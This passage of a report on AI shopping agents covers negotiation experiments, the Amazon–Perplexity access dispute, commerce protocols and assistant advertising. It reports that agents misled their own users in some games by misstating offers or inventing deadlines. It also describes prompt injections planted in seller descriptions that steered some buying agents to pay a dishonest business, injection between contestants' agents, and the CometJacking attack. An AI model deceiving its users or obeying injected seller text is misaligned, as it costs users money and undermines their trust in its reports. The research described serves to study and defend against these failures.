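| Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 35.2% |
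| Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 37.9% |

Upgrading the buyer's model added 10.4 points against the weaker seller but only 2.7 points against the stronger one. On average, the seller's model still mattered more (about 10.5 points) than the buyer's (about 6.5), but the imbalance was much smaller than in the shop experiment. This fits the idea that the list price and strong sellers each caused part of the imbalance there.

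Chance may also have made the seller and buyer effects in Project Deal look more similar than they were. The reported significance levels imply a margin of error of roughly $2.40 for the seller effect and $2 for the buyer effect, so the true seller effect could be several times the buyer effect, or the reverse.

These results are discouraging for ordinary shoppers, who mostly buy from companies that can afford good models and set list prices. Shoppers gain least from a better model of their own when they buy from such companies. An assistant that brings an offer from a competing seller may help them more than one that only haggles better.

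### Mistakes that cost the user money

Some agents agreed to deals that their users had ruled out. Stanford HAI gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent negotiated a "discount" and bought it for $900. In the same experiment, the small model Qwen2.5-7B went over budget about 12% of the time, GPT-3.5 about 6%, and the stronger models no more than 3%.

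Many buyer agents with generous budgets stopped haggling as soon as the price fell below what their user could afford, even when a lower price was available. Average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points between budget levels. Many agents also revealed their budget when the seller asked, despite instructions not to do so unless strictly necessary, and some then paid more than the list price. An assistant can therefore cost its richer users money without being disloyal, simply because it knows their budget. Users could protect themselves by understating their limit, but they would then miss some purchases they would have been happy to make.

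Liang and Xu found a sharp divide between older and newer models. In their main tests, the weakest group of models signed contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although the instructions forbade this. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest group never did. Nearly all of these contracts came from two models that do not reason step by step before answering. In most cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from reselling the goods.

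A short program that checks each deal against the user's limit before anyone signs would prevent many of these losses. The errors also seem to fade as cheap models improve, since the weakest models in these tests were already old. Small differences in bargaining skill may last longer, because they depend on how good a model is relative to its opponent.

### When agents must choose among many sellers

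The experiments so far mostly concern haggling with one seller. An assistant's other supposed advantage is that it can compare hundreds. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market that Microsoft built, with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Each customer wanted certain dishes from a restaurant, or certain jobs from a contractor, along with features such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search, ask businesses questions and pay for one of their offers. The customer gained the purchase's value minus its price if it met every requirement, and otherwise paid the price and gained no value.

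When the software handed each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When agents had to search for themselves, the leading companies' models did worse, but asking questions still helped them beat a shopper who bought the cheapest matching menu without checking the other requirements.

Raising the number of search results from three to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with very little reasoning, so it could probably have done better. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted them all, but this did not improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses filled the agents' working memory and produced poor early offers, which the agents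 then accepted.

Every model strongly favoured the first offer to arrive. Agents chose it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third, so the fastest business had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The order of the search results mattered much less. The leading models picked about equally often from each of the top three positions, so their problem was that they didn't wait for other offers.

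This bias could cancel the benefit of easier search. In Stigler's example of sellers asking $2 or $3, comparing three quotes lowers the expected price from $2.50 to $2.125. An agent that requests three quotes and accepts the first one still pays $2.50 on average. Sellers would also have less reason to cut prices, because answering faster would win more customers.

A provider may be able to fix this problem simply by programming its assistant to collect offers until a deadline and then compare them side by side. Researchers still treated the problem as unresolved in 2026. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents weigh price, quality and brand when booking, first checks whether a model's choices depend on the order of the options. If they do, the test cannot measure the model's preferences.

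### How sellers can manipulate a buying agent

Sellers can also write their descriptions to influence the software that reads them. Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses descriptions containing fake awards, invented customer reviews or false warnings that rival restaurants caused food poisoning. Other descriptions used prompt injection, which means planting text that a model may mistake for an instruction. One such text was presented as a system message instructing customers' agents always to choose that restaurant.

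Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks, and GPT-4.1 did nearly as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored the fake awards and reviews but sometimes followed the strongest injected instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models were easy to fool, and after reading injected instructions they often sent all their customers' money to the dishonest business. The quality gap between assistants is more serious here than in haggling, because a manipulated agent may buy the wrong meal altogether rather than overpay for the one its user wanted.

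Ordinary marketing affects agents too. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) tries to measure how strongly seller-controlled cues influence AI shoppers by finding the price change that would have the same effect. It cites earlier tests in which prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive texts shifted agents' choices in large, predictable ways. It also warns that its price equivalents depend on how the researchers word the prompt. These estimates show that a cue works, but they don't measure how much a seller would earn from it.

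Microsoft's simulation used invented businesses, and neither side learned from experience. Real sellers could try thousands of descriptions and keep those that fooled the most agents, and assistant providers could patch their products in response. The simulation therefore shows which weaknesses existed in 2025, but not which side would have the advantage once both adapted.

### What instructions can change

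Other experiments suggest that instructions matter, whereas Project Deal suggests they hardly do. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write a "strategic playbook" for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned more if their agents got a larger share, and they could test their instructions as often as they liked before submitting them.

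The agents' deals varied at least as much as those that people reached when they bargained over the same car themselves, so using software did not remove human differences. Personal characteristics such as gender and personality explained about 17% of the differences in results, even though the agents knew nothing about the people who had instructed them. Measures of the instructions' wording explained 63%. Imas and colleagues call the skill of telling an agent what one wants "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality. Better models made little difference in their experiment.

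Project Deal may have found so little effect because Claude interviewed everyone and turned their answers into instructions, so people who were bad at writing prompts did not have to write one. Anthropic also tested only whether a participant had asked for aggressive bargaining, which is a small part of what a playbook can contain. If the interviews do explain the result, providers could narrow the gap between users by interviewing them well instead of giving them an empty text box.

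*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for the same model, GPT-4o-mini. The resulting agents took part in about 120,000 negotiations. Warm, sympathetic agents closed more deals but got less from them, while dominant agents got more from the deals they closed. A tough agent is therefore a better choice for someone who can easily go elsewhere than for someone who badly needs a particular flat. Some contestants also used prompt injection against the other side's agent, a tactic with no equivalent in bargaining between people.

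Patience is easier to specify than tone. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In most of them, the instructions told both agents how quickly delay would shrink each side's profit. At a setting of 0.9, a profit of 100 counts as 90 if the agents agree in the second round and 81 in the third. At 0.4, it counts as 40 and then 16. The results followed the direction that bargaining theory predicts, but were less extreme:

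| Buyer's patience | Seller's patience | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |

Patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how agents split the surplus, compared with 8% for the models' capability. But the four factors in the calculation together explained only about 15% of all the variation, so patience explained about 14% of the total. The calculation also left out which company made the model, which mattered a great deal.

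A round of talks between agents takes seconds, so a user loses almost nothing by making an agent patient. This supports Schelling's idea of sending a delegate who is less desperate to agree. But when delay caused only small losses, five of the nine models earned more for the buyer if their instructions understated the buyer's patience. The agents also knew each other's settings, which a shop and its customer would normally keep secret. A provider would need to test the patience setting for each model instead of raising it for all of them.

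### Whether people should stay involved

Users can get AI help without handing over the whole negotiation. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of help in a bargaining game that 243 people played in groups of three. Players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. An "advisor" suggested offers, a "coach" commented on the player's own ideas, and a "delegate" made the moves itself. All three assistants used the same AI system, and players could decline its help on any turn.

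More people chose the advisor as their favourite (44%) than the delegate (19%), but only groups with access to the delegate gained significantly more in total. The AI's suggestions were better than people's own offers in all three versions, but players with an advisor or coach often changed or ignored them. The surplus of players who did not use the delegate also rose, by 21.6%, because other players' delegates proposed better trades. This game rewards finding exchanges that suit everyone, so the results are weak evidence about haggling over one price, where a buyer's saving is the seller's loss.

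Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, found that agents can negotiate better when their users are involved. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. An agent either got a written description of its user's wishes or could consult a user played by another model. Agents with a user to consult earned 13.7% more on average. A conversation before the negotiation alone produced about half of this gain, and a user who only said things like "I'll leave it to you" added nothing.

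The two results are compatible because Zhu and colleagues' players replaced good offers with worse ones, while Pan and colleagues' simulated users supplied information and approved the final deal. The gains in Pan and colleagues' study were largest in games with a fixed amount to divide, such as agreeing on the price of one product, and were close to zero in two games where both sides could gain by swapping items. The opposing agent in that study had nobody to consult. If both agents consulted their users, much of the benefit might cancel out.

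Agents also behaved worse when they consulted the user. In 14.3% of games, they misled their own users, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48, or by inventing a deadline. They misled or pressured the other side about twice as often. None of this was linked to better results. A user who approves each deal is therefore safer only if the approval screen shows the actual offer instead of the agent's account of it.

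### Would equal access to strong models equalise outcomes?

Giving everyone a strong model would prevent most of the arithmetic errors and budget violations and make crude manipulation harder, but it would not make outcomes equal. Vaccaro and colleagues' contestants all used the same model and still got very different results because they had written different instructions.

Identical agents do not necessarily split the surplus evenly. When Liang and Xu put the same model on both sides, the buyer got 38% of the surplus with GPT-5.2, 54% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 91% with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. These figures are not a measure of which model negotiates best. Qwen3-Max did so well as a buyer partly because the seller, also Qwen3-Max, was weak. When it sold to the other two companies' models, it kept only 27% of the surplus. Gemini 3 Pro did best against rivals, taking 67% as a buyer and 48%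 as a seller. All three were their companies' top models, so a user could pay for one company's strongest model and still lose to another's.

Unequal access does measurable harm. A household that lets a weak agent negotiate $10,000 of purchases a year would lose about $200 if the gap were 2%, as in the shop experiment, and about $1,200 if it were 12%, as in Project Deal. Shoppers who face list prices are probably nearer the lower figure. A household that spends $3,000 would lose only $60 at 2%, so it might sensibly decide not to pay for a better assistant. People with little money could then keep getting slightly worse prices than everyone else. Since Project Deal's participants hardly noticed worse deals, complaints and switching may do little to correct this.

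Companies may also have negotiating tools that are better than any general assistant. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports a tournament between language models and several kinds of specialised negotiating software, in which the two strongest specialised programs beat the language models in most comparisons. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller agent trained specifically to make a profit outperformed general models when several buyers were competing. It sounded out different buyers to find the one who would pay most, instead of reacting to the first high bid. A shop with such an agent would have an advantage even if all its customers used the best general model.

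The same kind of training can work for buyers. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer agent that was rewarded in training for good deals within its budget. Against a stubborn seller, it reached an agreement 40% of the time, compared with 6.6% for GPT-5.4, and scored higher on a measure that counts the buyer's gain. The trained model had 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour, while two of the general models it beat had 671 billion and 1 trillion. Running a specialist negotiator for ordinary shoppers therefore need not be expensive, but someone would have to train it for them.

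## Whether platforms can shut assistants out, 2000 to 2026

Even an assistant that bargains well can't use an offer it can't see. In the earlier bargaining example, if the rival seller's website blocks the assistant, the price stays at 80 instead of falling to 65.

An assistant needs access to listings and prices, which many sites show to everybody. It also needs access to the user's account, which holds past orders, member discounts and saved payment details. Public listings often leave out part of the price. When the ticket site StubHub held back its fees until late in the purchase, customers spent 21% more. An assistant that read only the listings would have missed those fees. To find the full price and place an order, it may have to log in as the user and reach the checkout page.

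### Two early cases against outside software

Bidder's Edge ran a website that let people search many auction sites at once. About 69% of the items in its database came from eBay, so it had much less to offer without eBay's listings. Its software sent eBay around 100,000 requests a day. eBay was willing to license searches that a customer had just asked for, but Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings regularly into its own database. When talks failed, eBay blocked the computers Bidder's Edge was using, so Bidder's Edge sent its requests through other machines.

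In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop sending automated requests to eBay's website. The judge relied on trespass to chattels, an old legal claim against interfering with someone's movable property, here eBay's servers. The requests made up only about 1.5% of those eBay received, but the judge reasoned that if the court allowed them, other companies would do the same and together they could slow the site down. Bidder's Edge closed in 2001. In 2003, in a case about unwanted email, California's highest court limited such claims to conduct that damages a computer system or impairs how it works, so a website's owner could no longer win one just because a visitor was unwelcome.

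Power Ventures let people see their accounts on several social networks in one place. In 2008 it ran a promotion that sent invitations to its users' friends through Facebook. Facebook told Power Ventures to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power Ventures switched to other addresses. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for California and other western states (the Ninth Circuit) found that Power Ventures had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking.

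Users had given Power Ventures permission to enter their Facebook accounts. The judges thought this permission might have been enough at first, but not after Facebook sent a letter telling the company to stop. They compared the situation to a bank customer who lends a friend the key to a safe-deposit box. If the friend arrives with a shotgun, the bank can throw the friend out, whatever the customer wants. This was a serious problem for personal assistants because a platform could overrule a user's choice of helper by sending a letter.

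### How Amazon and Perplexity came to court

Perplexity's dispute with Amazon began before it had a browser. In a letter titled *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) wrote that in November 2024 Perplexity was buying goods for its customers through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. This made returns difficult, and Perplexity agreed to stop. In 2025 it released Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop through the customer's own Amazon account.

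Browsers normally send each website a line of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software. Amazon wanted Perplexity's Comet browser to reveal when its assistant was active, which would have let Amazon block the assistant. Perplexity refused, and Comet identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past the barrier.

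Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. It relied heavily on *Power Ventures* because, as in that case, it had sent warnings and put up a block that the defendant evaded. On 9 March 2026, the district court found the question close but granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. It reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if Amazon's customers had given theirs. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the ban never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it a week later.

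### The screenshots on which the ruling turned

The appeal depended on how the assistant works. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The customer asks for a product, and the browser on the customer's computer loads a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
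3. Those servers work out the next step and send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which then sends the resulting request to Amazon.

Amazon therefore exchanges data only with the customer's computer. Amazon argued that this was a technicality. According to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025), the company told the district court that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and sends and receives the data, even if the data passes through the customer's machine.

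On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction against Perplexity. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the Supreme Court had said in 2021 that access means entering a system. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person", so it could not be the one that entered. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, so they had not entered either, and the court concluded that the customer had. The California law defines access more broadly, but the court reached the same conclusion because that law also depends on which person gains access or causes it.

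The judges also read the law narrowly because the CFAA is a criminal statute, and courts resolve real ambiguity in such laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were guilty of unauthorised access, its customers might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise shopping with a new kind of browser.

The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* rather than overturning it, because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains. They found that only the customer had entered Amazon's computers, which let them avoid deciding whether a customer's permission outweighs a platform's refusal.

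On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. The Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September, which left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### What Amazon can still do

The ruling that ended Amazon's injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent covers two laws and one product, and the judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Wilson Sonsini mentions other laws the court did not consider, such as the federal ban on circumventing technical protection of copyrighted works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore overstates the ruling in its headline summary, which says that retailers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar".

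An assistant that runs on its provider's servers has less legal protection than one that runs on the customer's laptop, even if both log in to the same account and make the same purchase. The provider's servers communicate directly with Amazon's, so *Power Ventures* may still apply. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid such direct connections. But an assistant that checks prices overnight works best on a server, because a laptop may be switched off. Running assistants on customers' devices also gives more influence to the companies that make browsers and operating systems.

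Amazon can also rely on contract law. In a footnote, the judges wrote that their ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray cite the dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ as an example of how much such terms can matter. The Ninth Circuit had held that hiQ probably did not break the CFAA, a federal hacking law, by collecting public LinkedIn profiles. The district court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on its access.

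A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. Customers have agreed to Amazon's terms, even if an assistant's provider has not. Amazon could close a customer's account, or it might accuse the provider of inducing customers to break their agreement. Law professor Eric Goldman, in a comment on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users if Perplexity is not responsible. Goldman worries that people will have to check every website's terms before visiting, but he also sees why the law might respect a site owner's clearly expressed wishes.

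The ruling does not require Amazon to let agents in. On 20 September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating terms Amazon's customers had accepted. *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

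Amazon had also used robots.txt, a file that tells automated software which pages to avoid, to ask several AI companies' bots to stay away. In November 2025 it added to the file the program ChatGPT uses to fetch live information for a user's question, according to Modern Retail (2025). An OpenAI working paper estimated that ChatGPT and its search product handled around 50 million shopping queries a day. The file has no legal force of its own, as EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes, so it keeps out only software whose makers choose to obey it.

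Technical blocking works best against agents that identify themselves. A website can often recognise traffic from a data centre, but an agent running in a customer's browser may look much like the customer. A provider that is honest about its agent can therefore lose access, while one that disguises its agent keeps access until the site finds a new way to detect it. Ordinary shoppers may also have to pass more checks to prove they are human.

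On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. The complaint relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with how its own servers worked. This could matter because the August ruling rested on the court's understanding of what those servers do. The judges also considered only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far, so a fuller record could still lead to a different result in the district court.

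### Whether the platforms' reasons hold up

Amazon says it needs to know about agents to keep customers' accounts safe. Kaba's letter cites an attack called CometJacking, in which one click on a malicious link could make Comet's assistant steal data. It also cites a security audit in which Comet visited an obvious phishing site and asked its user for bank details. According to Reuters (Sriram and Nair, 2025), Perplexity replied that login details stay on customers' own devices. That does not fully answer the objection, because an assistant that is already logged in can do harm without sending a password to anyone. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless found that Amazon had limited evidence of a cybersecurity risk to itself.

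Planted instructions are a real danger. In Microsoft's simulated market, they misled some agents but had almost no effect on agents running other models. These results support a security test open to any assistant, or a limit on what an agent may spend without its user's approval. They are a weaker argument for letting a marketplace exclude all its competitors' assistants.

Amazon also argues that agents shop badly. Comet might miss the best price or delivery option, and it does not offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. Muse bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages, so its suggestions may not reflect the customer's history. The judges thought customers would blame the assistant for a poor purchase because they had chosen to use it. That would give providers a reason to improve their assistants, but only if customers notice, and people in Anthropic's office market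 mostly did not. An assistant that makes some mistakes on Amazon can still be useful if it finds a better offer elsewhere, which Amazon's own pages are unlikely to show.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, and says they should likewise operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse keeps these in secure storage and cannot see people's passwords or payment methods. There are good reasons to want identification, such as tracing fraud and limiting excessive traffic. But Amazon wants agents both to identify themselves and to leave if told to. Providers would have much less to fear from identifying their agents if the agents did not then have to leave on request.

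Perplexity says Amazon's real reason for blocking shopping agents is advertising, a motive SiliconANGLE (2025) also suggested. Sellers won't pay to be seen by software that ignores sponsored listings. If such agents made a tenth of purchases and advertising fell in proportion, Amazon would lose about $5.6 billion a year, based on its 2024 advertising revenue. Shoppers could gain because they would see fewer paid placements and sellers would have less advertising cost to recover through prices. But Amazon could raise its commissions, which would cancel much of the saving.

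Amazon also has its own assistant to protect. In May 2026 it replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping, which answers in the main search bar by default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). In its appeal, Perplexity accused Amazon of blocking a rival to promote its own AI tools, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). Amazon's security concerns may still be valid, but this motive means it is not a neutral judge of which assistants are safe enough to admit.

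The dispute matters to many other businesses and groups. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) lists briefs from trade bodies for retailers, airlines and news publishers. Mozilla joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief the institute filed with civil liberties groups, in which they warned that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalists and researchers from using automated tools to study websites.

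### Access by agreement

Many shops would rather accept assistants on agreed terms than fight them. They can do this through a commerce protocol, a shared set of technical rules for passing product details, orders and payments between an assistant and a shop. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published one, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025. In January 2026, Google announced another, the Universal Commerce Protocol, which it had developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart.

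In OpenAI's original version, a shop supplied a list of its products with prices and stock. When a ChatGPT user chose one, the assistant asked the shop to open an order, and the shop replied with the delivery options and the total price, including tax. After the user confirmed, the assistant sent a payment token, a code that the shop could charge only up to a set amount. The shop could accept or reject the order and remained responsible for delivery and returns. OpenAI charged the shop a fee on each completed purchase and charged the user nothing extra.

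This solves several of the problems in the Perplexity case. The assistant doesn't need the user's password, the shop knows that an agent is buying, and neither side has to interpret pages designed for people. Payment companies have added further safeguards. In October 2025, for example, Visa introduced a way for agents to sign their requests cryptographically, so that a shop can tell a registered agent from an impostor. Google's payments protocol, introduced in September 2025, lets a user sign a record of what the agent may buy.

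Anyone can write software that follows these protocols, but each shop decides whether to connect to a particular assistant, and the assistant's provider decides which shops to show. A large provider can offer a shop millions of customers, while a small one may have to persuade thousands of shops one at a time or go through a company such as Shopify that serves many of them. Users may never see the lowest price if it is at a shop that has not joined.

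Another problem is that shops may pass the fee on to all their customers. An assistant in the user's own browser does not need this arrangement, but the shop may try to block it. Users could thus have to choose between a shop-approved assistant with reliable access and an independent one that may lose access at any time.

### Laws that require access

Banks once argued, much as Amazon does now, that outside software should stay out of their customers' accounts. Budgeting apps asked customers for their passwords, logged in as them, and read their bank pages. European law replaced much of this practice with a right of access, under rules known as open banking.

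Access to account data matters because the best deal often depends on how a person behaves. Suppose one bank account has no monthly fee but charges 30 per overdraft, while another costs 10 a month, or 120 a year, and charges nothing for overdrafts. A customer who overdraws twice a year pays 60 with the first account and should keep it, while one who overdraws six times pays 180 and should switch. An assistant can compare the published fees without special access, but it needs the customer's transactions to work out which account is cheaper for them.

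Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since January 2018, a bank must let a licensed or registered company read a customer's payment account or start a payment from it if the customer agrees. The bank cannot insist on a contract with that company or charge it for this basic access. It can refuse access if it has objective evidence that the access is unauthorised or fraudulent, but it must report the refusal to the regulator. Common rules and a public authority govern security, so a bank cannot use it as a general excuse to keep competitors out. In Britain, where the competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to open their systems, about 15 million people and businesses were using open banking by mid-2025.

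The United States has moved more slowly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau completed a similar rule in October 2024 that would have made banks share customers' data without charge. Banks sued, the bureau began to reconsider the rule in 2025, and a court stopped it from enforcing the rule in the meantime. JPMorgan Chase got data companies to agree to pay for access that had been free. Companies whose assistants depend on such data may have to pass the cost on to their users.

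No comparable law gives an assistant a general right to shop on a marketplace. The EU's Digital Markets Act comes closest. It covers a few very large companies, including Amazon, and its main obligations took effect in March 2024. These companies must give users, or anyone a user authorises, free and continuous access to the data the user provided or generated on the platform. An assistant could use this access to learn what its user has bought on Amazon. The rule does not explicitly allow the assistant to log in and place an order, and it does not cover the prices of goods the user has never looked at.

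The law also requires makers of the most important operating systems to give other companies' services the same access to device features that their own services get. This could help outside assistants compete with the phone maker's own.

| Route | Can the platform refuse? | What can the assistant do? | Cost of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own browser | Yes, by technical blocking or through its terms | Whatever the user could do | None |
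| Commerce protocol | Yes | See offers and place orders | Set by agreement |
| EU payment rules | Only with evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access | Read accounts and start payments | Free |
| Digital Markets Act data rule | Not for data the user provided or generated | Read that data | Free |

*Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) argues for a broader right of access to both people's data and the systems they depend on, so that a platform could not exclude someone because of the software they use. Boulos doubts that competition law can secure this access, because it deals with individual monopolies while refusing access is common across the industry. Salesforce, for instance, changed its terms to keep the AI search tool Glean from using data in Slack, the workplace messaging service it owns. Boulos works for Imbue, a company that makes agent tools and would benefit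 from such a right. The ACCESS Act, a narrower bill before the US Congress that Boulos supports, would require large platforms to build connections through which outside software could inspect and possibly delete a person's data, but it would not cover shopping.

Some legal scholars make a historical case for going further. In the 1930s, American law strengthened the outside help that workers and investors had in dealing with powerful companies, by protecting unions and regulating brokers and advisers. Consumer law mostly policed sellers and ignored anyone who might help buyers. That was understandable when nobody could afford to hire help with everyday shopping, but software has made such help cheap. These scholars see access rules as a complement to bans on hidden fees and other tricks, since regulators can't keep up with every new way of making prices harder to compare.

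A right of access has drawbacks. Someone must pay for the extra traffic, and a mistake in the rules could expose millions of accounts. Platforms might also comply poorly, with slow connections or incomplete data, which is why open banking needed technical standards and supervision as well as a legal right. Other large companies might benefit most. If a law made Amazon admit every assistant, Amazon would have to admit Muse, whose owner, Meta, earned nearly three times as much from advertising as Amazon did in 2024. Shoppers could then compare Amazon's prices with everyone else's, but they would be using an assistant whose provider, like Amazon, makes its money from sellers.

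## Who pays for the assistant, and whether it steers its user

Even an assistant that can see every offer has to recommend one, and its user can rarely check the choice without repeating the search. The provider can therefore favour whoever pays it. By October 2026 OpenAI was selling advertising in ChatGPT in 89 countries, and researchers had shown that language models can push people towards sponsored products without most people noticing.

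### Whose aims shape an assistant

Economists call someone who hands over a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. The agent usually knows more than the principal about what it did and why, so a bad agent is hard to catch. Stocker and Lehr think AI makes this harder still, because the person giving the instructions almost never built the software. Shadow principals, such as its developer, the company that runs it and that company's advertisers, may have already shaped it.

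Much of the influence over an assistant is hidden from its user. A provider can give the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user types anything. Developers choose the training data, and marketplaces can supply some facts and withhold others. Stocker and Lehr point out that people who believe they alone control an assistant have no reason to guard against this influence. People also come to depend most on the assistants that serve them best, so those assistants could harm them most if they later worked for someone else.

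### What each source of income rewards

Suppose an assistant compares two vacuum cleaners. The first costs 100 and would leave the user 50 better off. The second costs 150 and would leave the user only 30 better off, so recommending it costs the user 20. The provider's income depends on how it makes its money:

| How the provider earns | First cleaner | Second cleaner | Gain from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
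| Subscription only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advertising (the second maker pays 2 per click) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Commission of 5% | 5 | 7.50 | 2.50 |
| Own shop (margin of 10 on the first, 40 on the second) | 10 | 40 | 30 |

The provider also risks losing users who notice. If s is what it gains by steering a user, q is the chance that the user leaves because of it, and V is the future profit it would then lose, steering pays when

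s > q × V

If a provider would earn 10 by steering a user who is worth 100 to it, steering is profitable as long as fewer than one in ten such users leaves. If the user is worth only 8, steering is profitable even if every such user leaves. Providers therefore have more to lose by steering users who bring in more money.

A provider that earns its money from subscriptions has no reason to prefer one seller to another. It could still save money by searching fewer shops, or make cancelling difficult. A provider that charges for subscriptions can also have other income. ChatGPT Go subscribers, for example, pay $8 a month and still see advertisements.

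If advertisers pay each time someone sees an ad, the assistant's provider mainly wants an audience. If they pay per click, the provider earns more when users click, and a clear answer that names the best product and where to buy it may give users less reason to do so.

A provider paid by commission earns money only when the user buys something, so it earns nothing by advising someone to keep an old vacuum cleaner. If every shop pays the same percentage, the commission rate gives the provider no reason to favour one shop, but it still earns more when the user buys something more expensive.

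In this example, a retailer with its own assistant has the strongest motive to steer users, and it has no reason to let the assistant mention a cheaper rival, as in the earlier example of the hidden offer. But customers who ask Amazon's assistant for advice at least know that Amazon runs it. Bias may do more damage in an assistant that people think is independent.

Advertising also benefits users by funding assistants for people who can't pay. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a company that sells several tiers of an AI service and earns money from both subscriptions and ads. In the model, a legal limit on ads makes the cheaper tiers more pleasant to use, but the company then earns less from them and supplies lower quality. In one numerical example, consumers do best under a moderate limit. That result depends on the chosen numbers, but it is a reason to doubt that banning ads would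 always help users. Few people seem ready to pay to avoid ads. In *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, the consultancy Forrester expects only 6% to move to a paid tier.

### How advertising came to ChatGPT

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Harvard audience in May 2024 that combining ads with AI was "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort" (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). OpenAI announced ads on 16 January 2026 and began testing them on 9 February with logged-in American adults on its Free and Go tiers.

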